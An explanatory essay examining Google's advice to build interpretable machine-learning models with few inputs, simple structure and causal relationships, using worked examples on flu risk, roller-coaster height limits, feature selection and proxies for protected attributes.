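# Designing interpretable models: fewer inputs, simpler models and causal relationships

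## What does the advice say, and what makes a model interpretable?

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose workings a person can read and follow. A risk score that a nurse adds up by hand is interpretable, unlike a neural network with millions of weights. Demand for such models comes mostly from medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a prediction can decide something important about a person, and that person or the official responsible for the decision has reason to ask how the model arrived at it. Google advises developers who want an interpretable model to use few inputs, keep the model simple, and prefer causal relationships to correlations. Most of the research relevant to this advice concerns tabular data (rows of cases and columns of measurements) and applies only partly to images and text.

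### How a model learns from data

In supervised learning, a developer collects past cases, each with measured quantities (the inputs, or features) and a known outcome (the target). For a model that predicts who will catch flu this winter, each case is a person, the inputs might be age and vaccination, and the target is whether the person fell ill. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the outcomes in these training data as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the error, for instance the share of people for whom the model's prediction is wrong.

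A model with enough adjustable parts can achieve a low error on its training data by fitting coincidences in that particular sample, and it will then do badly on other people. This is called overfitting. Developers guard against it by holding back some cases, the test data, and measuring the error on those. A model is adequate if its error on unseen data meets a performance goal set in advance. Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers usually split the data at random, so the training and test cases come from the same population. The test error is therefore a fair guide to how the model will do on similar people, but a poor guide to how it will do in another country or decade.

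### Google's five recommendations

Google's *Responsible AI practices* has a section on interpretability, which Google defines as the degree to which people can question, understand and trust an AI system. Under the heading "Design the model to be interpretable" come five recommendations:

1. Use "the smallest set of inputs necessary for your performance goals", which makes it clearer what factors affect the model.
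2. "Use the simplest model that meets your performance goals."
3. "Learn causal relationships not correlations when possible." Google's example is to use height, not age, to predict whether a child can safely ride a roller coaster.
4. "Craft the training objective to match your true goal", for example by training for an acceptable probability of false alarms and not for accuracy.
5. Constrain the model so that its input-output relationships "reflect domain expert knowledge". A coffee shop closer to the user should be a likelier recommendation, all else being equal.

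The advice on the training objective affects how well the other four pieces of advice work. If fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, an alarm that never rings is right on 99.9% of days. It is also about as simple as a model can be, and it needs no inputs. A developer whose only performance goal is accuracy could fully follow the advice on inputs and simplicity and end up with this alarm.

The guidance dates from June 2018. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI Principles on 7 June, after employees had protested against its work on military drone footage. Google published technical practices for carrying out the Principles the same day, as 9to5Google reported in *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018). Six months later Google described the practices as technical recommendations with quarterly updates, and it still promised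 those updates in its *Responsible AI* progress report a year after the Principles. A March 2019 copy of the general part of Google AI's *Responsible AI Practices* already includes the sentence about the simplest model, next to a question about whether any features are redundant. By 10 June 2019 all five recommendations were in place, including the roller coaster example. They appear in Google's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2019), a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then planning federal standards for AI. The wording has barely changed since. Google replaced "explainable" with "interpretable" in the heading and kept the five points, although it has revised other parts of the document to cover generative AI.

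Google cites no study in support of any of the five recommendations. It also doesn't explain how a developer should measure simplicity. A developer could count the inputs, the adjustable weights, or the steps a person needs to work out one prediction, and a model that is simpler than another by one of these measures can be more complex by a different one.

The performance goal is the largest gap in the advice, because two of the recommendations depend on it entirely. Google tells developers to consult experts in the field about how much interpretability they need and why, but it does not say who should decide how much error is acceptable. In *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper for policymakers, Google asks governments to describe minimum standards of explanation for different industries. It adds that setting target levels of accuracy and explanation for an application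 helps to identify which algorithms suit it. Where no regulator has set these targets, the developer has to choose them. A demanding enough goal can leave the advice with no practical effect. In later comments to NIST, Google (2020) wrote that a much simpler model than GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, could be significantly less accurate on many tasks. If the goal is GPT-3's accuracy, the simplest model that meets it may be one that nobody can interpret.

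### Correlation and cause

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. Supervised learning trains a model to use correlations whether or not they are causal, and the result can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a flu-risk model's weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how this happens.

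| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 96 of 800 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Among both the old and the young, vaccinated people catch flu less often than unvaccinated people. In the population as a whole, vaccinated people catch it more often, because most of them are old and the old are more vulnerable. A model that has vaccination as its only input will therefore predict a higher risk for vaccinated people. Its predictions are correct for this population, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the vaccine does harm.

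Age is a confounder here because it affects both an input (vaccination) and the target (flu), which produces a correlation between them that is not due to the vaccine's effect. A causal graph represents such a situation with a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In this graph, arrows run from age to vaccination, from age to flu, and from vaccination to flu. The causal parents of flu are the quantities with an arrow straight into it, age and vaccination. Which quantities are parents depends on what else is in the graph. If somebody adds a measure of immune strength, and age affects flu only by weakening the immune system, then immune strength becomes a parent of flu and age becomes an indirect cause.

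Other inputs predict the target without causing it. Reading glasses would predict flu in these data because old people own more of them. They are a proxy, an input that is useful only because it correlates with something else that matters. An anti-causal input is one that the target affects, as flu affects body temperature. Elsewhere in its guidance, Google uses an anti-causal example to warn about correlation. A model may learn that people who buy basketball shoes are taller on average, but buying the shoes doesn't make them taller. Presumably, being tall makes people more likely to play basketball and therefore to buy the shoes.

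Readability does not remove any of these problems. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) warns that even a naturally interpretable regression model, which fits a weight to each input, will not reflect a causal relationship unless the analyst identifies a set of variables that deals with all the confounders and adjusts for them. In the flu table, this means comparing old people with old people and young people with young people. That works because the example is invented and age is its only confounder. With real data, an analyst can seldom be sure of having accounted for every confounder.

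The difference between a cause and a correlate matters most when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which can arise when the place, period or population (the environment) is new. Google gives the example of a shoe detector that was trained on stock photographs and does poorly on pictures from users' phones. The flu model's data would shift if a school campaign vaccinated most young people. The vaccine would affect the body as before, but the link between vaccination and old age, which the one-input model relied on, would weaken or disappear.

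### Simulating a model, reading its parts, trusting its training

People who call a model interpretable can mean quite different things by it. Lipton separates three of them, under the general name of transparency.

Simulatability is the strictest sense. It requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but human capacity does not vary by many orders of magnitude. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites an old psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. That limit could apply to the whole model or to the steps needed for one prediction. For example, a decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, or leaf. A balanced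 tree with 1,024 leaves is too big to hold in the head, but a person can follow a single case through it by answering ten questions. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, because a deep tree, or a linear model with thousands of inputs, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability is a less demanding test, which requires every input, number and calculation to have a meaning that a person can state. For example, a branch of a decision tree might cover patients with diastolic blood pressure above 150. A linear model with 2,000 well-labelled inputs can pass this test even though nobody could simulate it, while a short model fails if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. As the flu example shows, the stated meaning of a weight ("the effect of vaccination") can be wrong when another input is missing.

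Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the trained model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with new data. That is reassuring when a system retrains itself every night without human supervision, but it would not help a person who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

Using fewer inputs and a simpler model mainly improves simulatability, but this is also where the advice reaches its limit soonest, because nobody can trace a prediction from a million pixels by hand. Experts can sometimes get around this by building better inputs, if they already know what to measure. *How transparency changed over time* describes a detector of clouds in Arctic satellite pictures that used three simple features, based on climate scientists' knowledge, to classify clouds with high accuracy using a fairly simple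 formula.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and explain it afterwards. Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation describes a black box after it has been trained. It may be a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most, or a set of similar past cases.

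Rudin's main objection is that such explanations cannot be wholly faithful. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because a second model can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations. The formula is secret, so outsiders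 cannot read it to settle the question. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas a readable model would show the omission.

Heat maps show which parts of a picture a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin reproduces an example where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Lipton is more forgiving of explanations produced after the fact. People explain their decisions this way too, possibly through a different process from the one that produced them, and most of us find these explanations useful. Explaining an opaque model after the fact also lets a developer keep its accuracy. Google likewise told NIST that an outside analysis after something has gone wrong may help investigators more than explanatory functions in every product. Rudin's case is strong for bail decisions,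 where the stakes are high and a short model with a handful of inputs might do as well. It is weaker for a system like GPT-3, which has no interpretable alternative of similar ability. Rudin's proposal to call these explanations "summaries of predictions" and read them as trends in what the model does seems a sensible middle course.

### Where the recommendations pull apart

Using few inputs, keeping a model simple and relying on causes are different goals, and a model can meet some without meeting the others. Rudin lists sparsity (having few parts in use) and causality as separate constraints that a designer may place on a model. For example, a flu model that gives one point for owning reading glasses and one for holding a pensioner's bus pass has two inputs and needs only addition, but both inputs are proxies for age, not causes of infection. A model built only on the causes of infection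 might need exposure at work, exposure at home, immune strength, vaccination and the time since vaccination, with the effect of each depending on the others, and would be too complex for anyone to run in their head.

A model with few inputs is not necessarily simple either. For example, a model could predict flu risk from age alone but use a curve with a hundred bends. A model with many inputs can also be easy to follow, such as a checklist that counts how many of forty symptoms a patient has.

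Sometimes the recommendations conflict. Suppose the performance goal for the flu model is low enough that a model using only vaccination meets it. A developer who wants the fewest inputs will drop age, which will change the sign of the weight on vaccination. The smaller model is easier to read and still predicts well enough who falls ill in that population, but a health official who used its one weight to guide policy would stop vaccinating people.

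## Why judge a roller-coaster rider by height rather than age?

Google offers the roller coaster as its only illustration of learning causes, and doesn't explain it. The reasoning behind it is presumably that a restraint (a lap bar, or a harness that comes down over the shoulders) protects a rider only if it fits, that a small body can slip out of it, and that young children are small. As a causal graph, this is a chain:

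age → height → restraint fit → safety

Every arrow in the chain is causal, so age also affects safety, but less directly than height does. The reading glasses in the flu example, by contrast, predict illness without affecting it. Google is therefore comparing two causes, and the case for height depends on what can change between age and height.

### What age adds once height is known

Under this graph, age adds nothing. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

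P(safe | height, age) = P(safe | height)

The left-hand side is a sum over the ways the restraint might fit. Each term is the probability of that fit at this height multiplied by the probability of a safe ride with that fit. Age does not appear in any term, because fit depends only on height and safety depends only on fit. A six-year-old and a nine-year-old who are both 125 cm tall are therefore equally safe.

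A model that has only the child's age must, in effect, guess the height first:

P(safe | age) = the sum, over all heights, of P(safe | height) × P(height | age)

The first factor concerns bodies and restraints, while the second describes how tall children of that age are in a particular population. If the ride opens in a country with shorter children, the second factor changes and predictions from age become less accurate. Predictions from height use only the first factor, which stays the same.

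### Counting the errors

Growth charts supply the second factor. Kuczmarski, Ogden and Guo (2002), in *2000 CDC Growth Charts for the United States*, list three numbers for each sex and month of age: the median height M, a measure of spread S, and a number L that corrects for skew. The CDC, the US public health agency behind the charts, gives a formula for how many standard deviations a height X lies above or below the median:

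z = ((X/M)^L − 1) / (L × S)

For boys aged seven and a half, M is 125.1 cm, S is 0.0447 and L is 0.576. A 48-inch limit is 121.92 cm, so z is −0.58 and 28% of these boys are under the limit. The same calculation for girls gives 30%.

The table compares two rules for deciding who may ride, using a hypothetical group of 100 children of each age from six to nine. Half the children of each age are boys and half are girls, and all are midway between birthdays. We assume that the restraint holds every child who is at least 48 inches tall and no shorter child.

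| | Under 48 in, age 6 | Age 7 | Age 8 | Age 9 | Errors of "7 or older" | Errors of "48 in or taller" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heights from the growth charts | 73 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 0 |
| Every child 4 cm shorter (invented) | 91 | 56 | 21 | 5 | 91 of 400 | 0 |

Only the heights in the first row are data. The ride, its limit, the perfect restraint, the equal numbers at each age and the 4 cm are assumptions.

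The age rule makes 64 errors by turning away 27 six-year-olds who are tall enough and admitting 37 older children who are too short. In the shorter population, it wrongly turns away 9 children and wrongly admits 82. The total rises by less than half, but the wrongful admissions, which are the dangerous errors, more than double. A developer who noticed the change could refit the rule, but the best age limit, eight, would still make 79 errors, more than the 64 in the original population.

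The charts are more than twenty years old, but newer measurements are similar. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a US survey from August 2021 to August 2023. The median height at ages six to seven was 48.3 inches for boys and 48.1 for girls, so about half of that age group was under 48 inches. The charts imply 51%. At ages eight to nine, fewer than 5% were under 48 inches, compared with 4% in the charts. This is a rough check, since the survey measured only 270 six- and seven-year-olds and had a response rate of about 26%.

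The zeros in the last column are unrealistic, because no restraint separates safe riders from unsafe ones perfectly by height. Suppose instead that 5% of the taller children would be unsafe and 10% of the shorter ones would be safe. The height rule then makes about 26 errors in the first population and 29 in the second, while the age rule makes about 79 and 102. The height rule's total rises slightly because the second population has more of the shorter children, for whom the rule is wrong more often. The chance of a safe ride at a given height is still the same in both populations.

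### Who was allowed to ride, and who got hurt

Those zeros are also suspect because the table counts a child as safe if the child reaches the height limit, which makes the height rule right by definition. A developer can make the same circular mistake with real records without noticing.

Suppose a park has records of which of 400 children its operators let on, and a developer trains a model to predict "allowed to ride" as a substitute for "safe". If the operators enforced a 48-inch limit, height would predict the label perfectly, while age would get 64 of the children wrong. If they had instead admitted everybody aged seven or older, the results would be reversed. Either way, the model would only reproduce the park's rule. Elsewhere in its guidance, Google asks developers to consider when the gap between the label they have and the thing they want to predict would cause problems.

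Injury records don't have this flaw, because a height measurement doesn't determine who gets hurt, but they have others. Operators turn away children below the limit, so the records contain almost nothing about them. The shortest riders also tend to be the youngest, which makes it hard to tell whether their height or their age explains their injuries. *Minimum Height Restrictions*, a safety guide for parents, cites accident reports from state agencies as showing that children who barely meet the limit are at significantly higher risk of falling or being thrown from a ride, but it gives no figures. Either poorly fitting restraints or young children standing up would produce this pattern. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to compare riders of the same height and different ages.

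Using a model to decide who can ride can make the gap in the records permanent. Nobody finds out whether a child who was turned away would have been safe, so if the model's limit is too high, the park can't learn this from its own records. This would be an example of the feedback loops from a system's earlier decisions that Google warns developers about.

### Age also affects behaviour

The simple chain leaves out what children do once they are in the seat. *Find the Ride that Fits*, another guide for parents, describes young children who slide under the lap bar or pull their feet up onto the seat. A child who feels unstable may panic, and one confused by a temporary stop may try to get off. Older children are not always safer, because slow rides may bore them and tempt them into horseplay.

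This adds a second path to the graph:

age → behaviour → safety

Height no longer captures all the information that age provides about safety, so P(safe | height, age) and P(safe | height) can differ. In the survey by Fryar and colleagues, about 5% of four- and five-year-olds were already around 48 inches tall. A height rule treats them the same as short nine-year-olds.

The second path also weakens the stability that made height attractive. In the growth-chart population, six-year-olds make up about 9% of the children who pass the 48-inch limit. In a population where everybody is 4 cm shorter, they make up about 4%, because children reach 48 inches at an older age. If six-year-olds are more likely than nine-year-olds to climb out, the chance of a safe ride at a given height will differ between the two populations. A model that used both height and age could allow for this, but it would need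 two inputs instead of one.

The best available evidence on how much behaviour matters in practice is limited. Stenzler's *A Retrospective Study of Amusement Ride Restraint and Containment Systems* compared accident data with industry control data, looking mainly for the problems of riders with unusual bodies. Physical limitation, cognitive ability and behaviour were each associated with how the restraint failed. These associations support a graph with more than one path to an accident, but they concern the type of failure and don't show how much a year of age changes a child's risk.

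Ride standards already use age and height for different purposes. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Design of Amusement Rides and Devices* (2023) sets extra requirements for rides that carry both adults and children under 48 inches. One way to meet them is to have a supervising companion ride with the child. The companion must meet all the criteria for riding alone and be about 14 or older, unless the park has its own proven practice for choosing companions. The standard therefore uses height to identify which children need help, and age as a sign that a companion has the judgement to give it. The 2026 edition keeps a separate appendix on riders under 48 inches.

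How much the behaviour path matters also depends on the ride. On gentle rides, ASTM International allows restraints that riders can open themselves. If a children's ride relies on such a latch and doesn't require a companion, the latch must be hard for a child to open, for example by being out of reach or taking at least 9 pounds of force. On rides with the strongest forces, only the operator may unlock the main restraint. A child's urge to get out is therefore more dangerous on a slow ride with a simple latch than on a coaster with a locked harness, as long as the harness fits. So age could be worth including in a model for one ride even if it is nearly useless for another.

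### Height is a stand-in for fit

Height is a proxy for other traits that make a rider safe. According to *Minimum Height Restrictions*, parks use it because an operator can measure it easily, though it only roughly approximates age, body size or maturity. The guide adds that some height limits are meant to test maturity, with height used in place of age. On those rides, age is closer than height to what makes a rider safe, which is the reverse of Google's example.

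Even where the limit concerns size, height isn't the only measurement that matters. Two children of the same height can differ in girth and in whether their feet reach the floor so that they can brace themselves. Fit can also depend on who is in the next seat. *Find the Ride that Fits* explains that when an adult and a small child share one lap bar, the bar closes against the adult and leaves the child loose. Some parks have addressed this by adding a lap belt or wrapping the bar in thick foam, which makes a child of 115 cm safer. So P(safe | height) may change when the ride is modified, even if it stays the same for different groups of children. A model trained on injuries from before such a change would be out of date.

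Being taller is not always safer, either. Large riders may not fit a rigid restraint, and in rare cases one that is too tight can break a rib. Long arms also reach further out of the car, so ASTM International tells designers to plan the clear space around a rider for a man (or boy, on a children's ride) at the 95th percentile of size, with at least 3 inches of extra reach. A model trained only on six- to nine-year-olds would have no data on these risks. It would learn that taller children are safer and, depending on its form, might extend that pattern to adults. Following Google's advice to build in expert knowledge could make the mistake worse. If a developer required that predicted safety never fall as height rises, which sounds sensible for children, the tallest riders would always get the highest scores.

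### The Orlando FreeFall accident

In March 2022, 14-year-old Tyre Sampson fell to his death from the Orlando FreeFall, a 430-foot drop tower in Florida. He was 6 feet 5 inches tall and weighed well over 300 pounds, Insurance Journal reported. The accident report described his harness as still down and locked, according to the TV station WTSP.

The state hired Quest Engineering & Failure Analysis to examine the ride. The firm's engineers found that the gap between restraint and seat was normally about 3.3 inches but could be as wide as 7.1 inches on his seat. The ride would normally start only if sensors on each seat confirmed that the harness had come down far enough. East Idaho News reported that somebody had moved the sensors on two of the 30 seats, including his. As a result, both safety lights came on and the ride could start although he was not secure. The engineers named the misadjusted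 sensor as the primary cause and found no mechanical or electrical failure.

Two investigators, each over six feet tall and weighing between 200 and 300 pounds, also tested the gap and could slip through when it was between six and ten inches wide, according to Theme Park Insider's *Report Blames Sensor Adjustment for Orlando FreeFall Accident* (2022). A gap of that size was therefore dangerous for people lighter than Sampson too.

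Nikki Fried, the state commissioner responsible for the investigation, said that the ride's operator had adjusted the sensors, as reported in News4Jax's *Orlando drop tower operator adjusted sensors in seat teen fell from* (2022). The engineers did not say who had moved the sensors, when or why. They wrote that many other factors may have contributed to the accident, and that their findings did not establish that the ride was safe even with the harness in its normal position. They called for a full review of the ride's design and operation.

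A minimum height could not have screened for this accident, since Sampson would have passed any such limit. The ride's published maximum weight was more relevant, and by his family's account he exceeded it, but he was able to board. The last protection was measuring the position of the harness on his body, which was much more directly related to the danger than his height or weight. That measurement failed because the sensor's signal is an effect of the harness's position, and moving the sensor changed which positions would turn on the lights.

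### How close to the outcome to measure

In the roller coaster example, as with immune strength in the flu example, a measurement closer to the outcome becomes the causal parent once a developer adds it. Height replaces age, and the gap between the restraint and the rider's body replaces height, so causes are not the fixed class of inputs that the example suggests. A developer could go further and measure how far the rider moves in the seat when the ride drops, and there is no stopping point in the advice to "learn causal relationships".

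Choosing an input closer to the outcome leaves fewer causal links that might change. A rule based on age fails if children are shorter than expected. A rule based on height avoids that problem, but fails if the park changes the lap bar or if a child has an unusual build. Measuring the gap between the child and the lap bar accounts for both, but not for panic or horseplay.

Causes nearer the outcome are also harder to measure, and the measurements come later. A parent can give a child's age when buying the ticket. An operator can check height at the entrance in a few seconds, though some parents put napkins in their children's shoes to make them taller. The operator can't measure the gap until the child is in the seat, and would have to measure it for every rider on every ride, using equipment that can be wrong. When a model has to predict in advance, it may not be able to use the nearest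 cause because that cause may not exist yet.

Height is a reasonable compromise at the entrance to a queue, where the operator must decide quickly and the worst errors involve small children, but it cannot replace a check of the restraint. For rides with the strongest forces, ASTM International requires two restraints or one that fails safely, an external signal of the restraint's position, and a way for the operator to check the restraint by eye or by hand before every ride. If a monitored device fails, the ride must either not start or come to a stop.

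## How do you find the smallest set of inputs that does the job?

The roller coaster example involved a choice between two or three inputs, but a bank or hospital may hold hundreds about each person, many of which overlap. Google advises using the smallest set that meets the performance goal. With that many inputs, finding the set requires a search and a decision about how much error to accept for a shorter list.

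### The problem and the tolerance

Write S for a set of inputs, |S| for the number of inputs in it, and Err(S) for the error on unseen data of a model trained on those inputs alone. The developer's problem is to

minimise |S|, subject to Err(S) ≤ Err(best) + ε

Err(best) is the lowest error that any set achieves, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the extra error the developer will accept for a shorter list. *Goals of Feature Selection*, part of an online textbook, describes the same aim, which is to reduce the number of predictors "as far as possible without compromising predictive performance". A developer with an absolute goal, such as an error of at most 15%, replaces the right-hand side with 0.15. The tolerance is useful when there is no such goal.

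A common way to set ε is the one-standard-error rule, which makes ε equal to one standard error of the best model's estimated error. Both the estimate and its standard error come from cross-validation. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. The average of the ten errors estimates Err(S). Their standard deviation divided by √10 is the standard error, which indicates how far the estimate might move with a different sample.

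Suppose the cross-validated error is 0.152 with 2 inputs, 0.141 with 4 and 0.138 with 10, and the standard error is 0.004. The limit is 0.138 + 0.004 = 0.142. The smallest model within the limit has 4 inputs, so the developer chooses that one. The 10-input model's error is only 0.003 lower, which could easily be due to chance in the sample, so the case for six more inputs is weak.

Oddly, more data can change which model the rule selects, even if the three models' errors stay the same. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.002 and the limit to 0.140. The error of the model with 4 inputs would then exceed the limit, and the developer would have to use the model with 10. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. A gap of 0.003 means three more mistakes per thousand people, which hardly matters for music recommendations but might matter a great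 deal for cancer screening. If a developer can estimate the harm mistakes do, that is a better basis for ε than the standard error.

### Searching for the list

The most thorough method is best-subset search, in which the developer trains a model on every possible set of inputs and keeps the smallest set within the tolerance. Each additional input doubles the number of sets, so there are 1,024 sets for 10 inputs, about a million for 20 and about 1.1 trillion for 40. At a thousand models a second, the search over 40 inputs would take about 35 years. Optimisation software can shorten the search by skipping groups of sets that it proves cannot beat the best one found so far. *Goals of Feature Selection* points out that even a completed search may not find the best set, because of noise in the data.

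Forward selection takes much less computation. It starts with no inputs, tries each one alone and keeps the best. It then tries each remaining input alongside those it has kept, and repeats this until adding another doesn't help. Choosing 4 inputs out of 40 takes 40 + 39 + 38 + 37 = 154 models, whereas trying every set of exactly four would take 91,390. The method can miss inputs that are useful only together. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end might be on when exactly one switch is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so forward selection has no reason to add either, even though the two together predict it perfectly.

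Leave-one-input-out tests work in the opposite direction. The developer starts with the full model, retrains it without each input in turn, and records how much the error rises. The developer then drops the input whose removal raised the error least and repeats the tests on the remaining inputs. Repeating the tests matters because inputs can duplicate each other. If a model has height in both centimetres and inches, the first round will show that each is unnecessary, because the other is still there. A developer who dropped both at once would lose height altogether.

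The lasso selects inputs and fits the model in one step. It applies to linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The lasso chooses the weights β that

minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome for case i and xᵢⱼ is that case's value for input j. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ (lambda) sets how heavy it is. An input with a weight of zero has dropped out of the model.

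If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the solution takes a simple form known as soft-thresholding. Each weight b from ordinary fitting, without the penalty, becomes

sign(b) × max(|b| − λ, 0)

Suppose the ordinary weights are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and λ is 0.5. The lasso weights are then 1.5, 0.1 and 0, so the third input drops out. As its weight rises from zero, the fit at first improves at a rate of 0.3 per unit while the penalty grows at a rate of 0.5, so any weight above zero would increase the penalty by more than it improves the fit. A penalty on the squares of the weights, ½λβ² in place of λ|β|, would shrink the weights to about 1.33, 0.4 and 0.2 and keep all three inputs.

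A developer tries many values of λ and picks the largest one whose cross-validated error is within the tolerance. The inputs must first be on a common scale, because a height in metres needs a weight a hundred times larger than the same height in centimetres and so is penalized more. The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps (from 2.0 to 1.5 in the example above), so some developers use it only to choose the inputs and then refit the model without the penalty.

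### Why selection belongs inside cross-validation

Choosing the inputs using all the data and then cross-validating the chosen model can make a useless model look good. Suppose a developer has 100 cases, with a target and 1,000 inputs all decided by separate coin tosses. Each input matches the target in about 50 cases, but the best of the 1,000 will match it in about 66. A model that copies that input has an error of about 34% here. Cross-validation gives 34% again, because the developer used the test cases to choose the input, but the error on new cases is 50%.

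The developer can fix this by repeating the whole selection in every round. Each round starts from all 1,000 inputs. The developer chooses the one that best matches the target in 90 cases and tests it on the other 10. An input that matched best by chance in the 90 cases has no advantage in the other 10, so the estimate is about 50%, which is correct.

The ten rounds may well produce ten different lists, so cross-validation measures the error of the selection procedure. The developer then runs that procedure once on all the data to get the final list. If the developer has also used the cross-validated errors to choose how many inputs to keep, the lowest of those errors will be slightly optimistic, for the same reason as the 34%. An unbiased estimate of the final model's error requires test data that was not used in any of these choices.

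### Different lists, equal accuracy

Real inputs are usually correlated, which makes the smallest set much less definite. If two inputs are exact copies and together deserve a weight of 1, the lasso can give all of it to either one or half to each, with the same fit and penalty. When the inputs are merely similar, which one is selected depends on chance differences between samples. If a dataset contains five such pairs and the procedure in effect picks one input from each as if by coin toss, two samples from the same population will produce the same list only once in 32 times, even though all the lists predict about equally well.

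*Goals of Feature Selection* warns that when inputs far outnumber cases, many sets with no inputs in common are likely to perform almost equally well. A developer can check for this by rerunning the selection on random resamples of the data and counting how often each input is selected. Low counts can be misleading, because two interchangeable inputs may each be selected half the time even though the model always needs one of them.

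Lists that are equally accurate overall can still treat individuals differently. A Rashomon set is the set of models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one's. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cite a proof that if the best model has error e, any model within tolerance ε of it disagrees with it on at most a share 2e + ε of cases. For a yes-or-no target, this is because two models disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. In the worst case, where their mistakes fall on different people, two models that are each wrong about 10% of people therefore disagree about 20% of them.

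A dropped input can also still affect a model's predictions through its proxies. Suppose the target depends on one input with a weight of 2 and not at all on a second, and the two inputs are on the same scale with a correlation of 0.9. If the developer drops the first, ordinary fitting gives the second a weight of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The model then predicts fairly well from the second input alone, even though changing that input in the real world would not change the target.

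A short list therefore shows which inputs affect the model, as Google intends, but not what matters in the world. None of the methods above can identify which of those inputs are causes.

### Deleting a protected attribute

The same reasoning applies to protected attributes, such as race or sex, which the law often forbids as grounds for a decision. If such an input is deleted, the model may still get much of the same information from other inputs. The figures in this example are invented.

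| | Lives in the north | Lives in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 people, 90% repay | 200 people, 90% repay |
| Group B | 200 people, 70% repay | 800 people, 70% repay |
| Prediction from area alone | 86% | 74% |

Area doesn't help a lender predict repayment once the lender knows the group. A model given the group predicts 90% for everyone in group A and 70% for everyone in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the developer removes the group from the inputs, the model uses area instead. Its average prediction is then 83.6% for group A and 76.4% for group B, a gap of 7.2 points. A second proxy with the same 80–20 split, independent of area within each group, would widen the gap to 10.6 points. With enough proxies, the model could reproduce nearly the whole 20-point gap.

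So deletion reduces the attribute's influence here but does not remove it. Results on real data are also mixed. *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), describes a study that varied the number of inputs and measured the effect on gaps between groups. When the protected attribute was even moderately correlated with the target, using it directly made the model much less fair. The other results depended on how the protected attribute, the other inputs and the target were correlated, and Ferry and colleagues conclude that these results do not generalise.

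Deleting an input can also hide a gap that would otherwise be visible in a short model. One of the credit-default models in the work of Langlade and colleagues adds up points for six yes-or-no inputs and predicts default if the total is more than 10. Late payment in each of two particular months adds 5 points, and being female adds 2. A man who was late in both months and has no other points scores 10, so the model doesn't predict default, but it does for a woman with the same record, who scores 12. Anyone reading the model can see this difference. If the developer removed sex and retrained, some of it might survive in the weights of the other inputs, where a reader would be unlikely to notice it. To find out, the developer would have to compare predictions for men and women, which would still require recording sex in the test data.

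### The engineering case for fewer inputs

Developers have a reason to drop some inputs even if nobody ever reads the model, because inputs have to be maintained. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on their experience as engineers at Google. It argues that machine-learning systems easily accumulate technical debt, a software engineering term for the extra work later that results from doing something quickly now. Some of this debt comes from inputs that add little or nothing to accuracy.

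Unneeded inputs get into a model in several ways. An input may have been useful early on and become redundant when better ones were added. A team short of time may test a group of inputs together, find that the group helps, and add all of them, including some that do nothing. Researchers are also tempted to add an input for a tiny gain in accuracy. And when two inputs are strongly correlated but one is more directly causal, many training methods give both equal weight or even favor the less causal one. The model can then fail if the correlation changes.

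Their example is a shop that changes its product numbers. To ease the transition, engineers give the model both the old number and the new one. New products have only new numbers, but the model continues to rely on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong, even though the model never needed the old numbers.

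A model can also get worse when one of its inputs improves. If another team's system supplies a figure that is always too high, the model learns to compensate. When that team corrects the figure, the compensation becomes an error. Sculley and colleagues sum up this entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", since a change in one input can alter the best weights for all the others. Each input may also need special handling. Their examples are an input that was logged wrongly for a few days in September, one with no data before October, and one that cannot be used with another because the system would respond too slowly.

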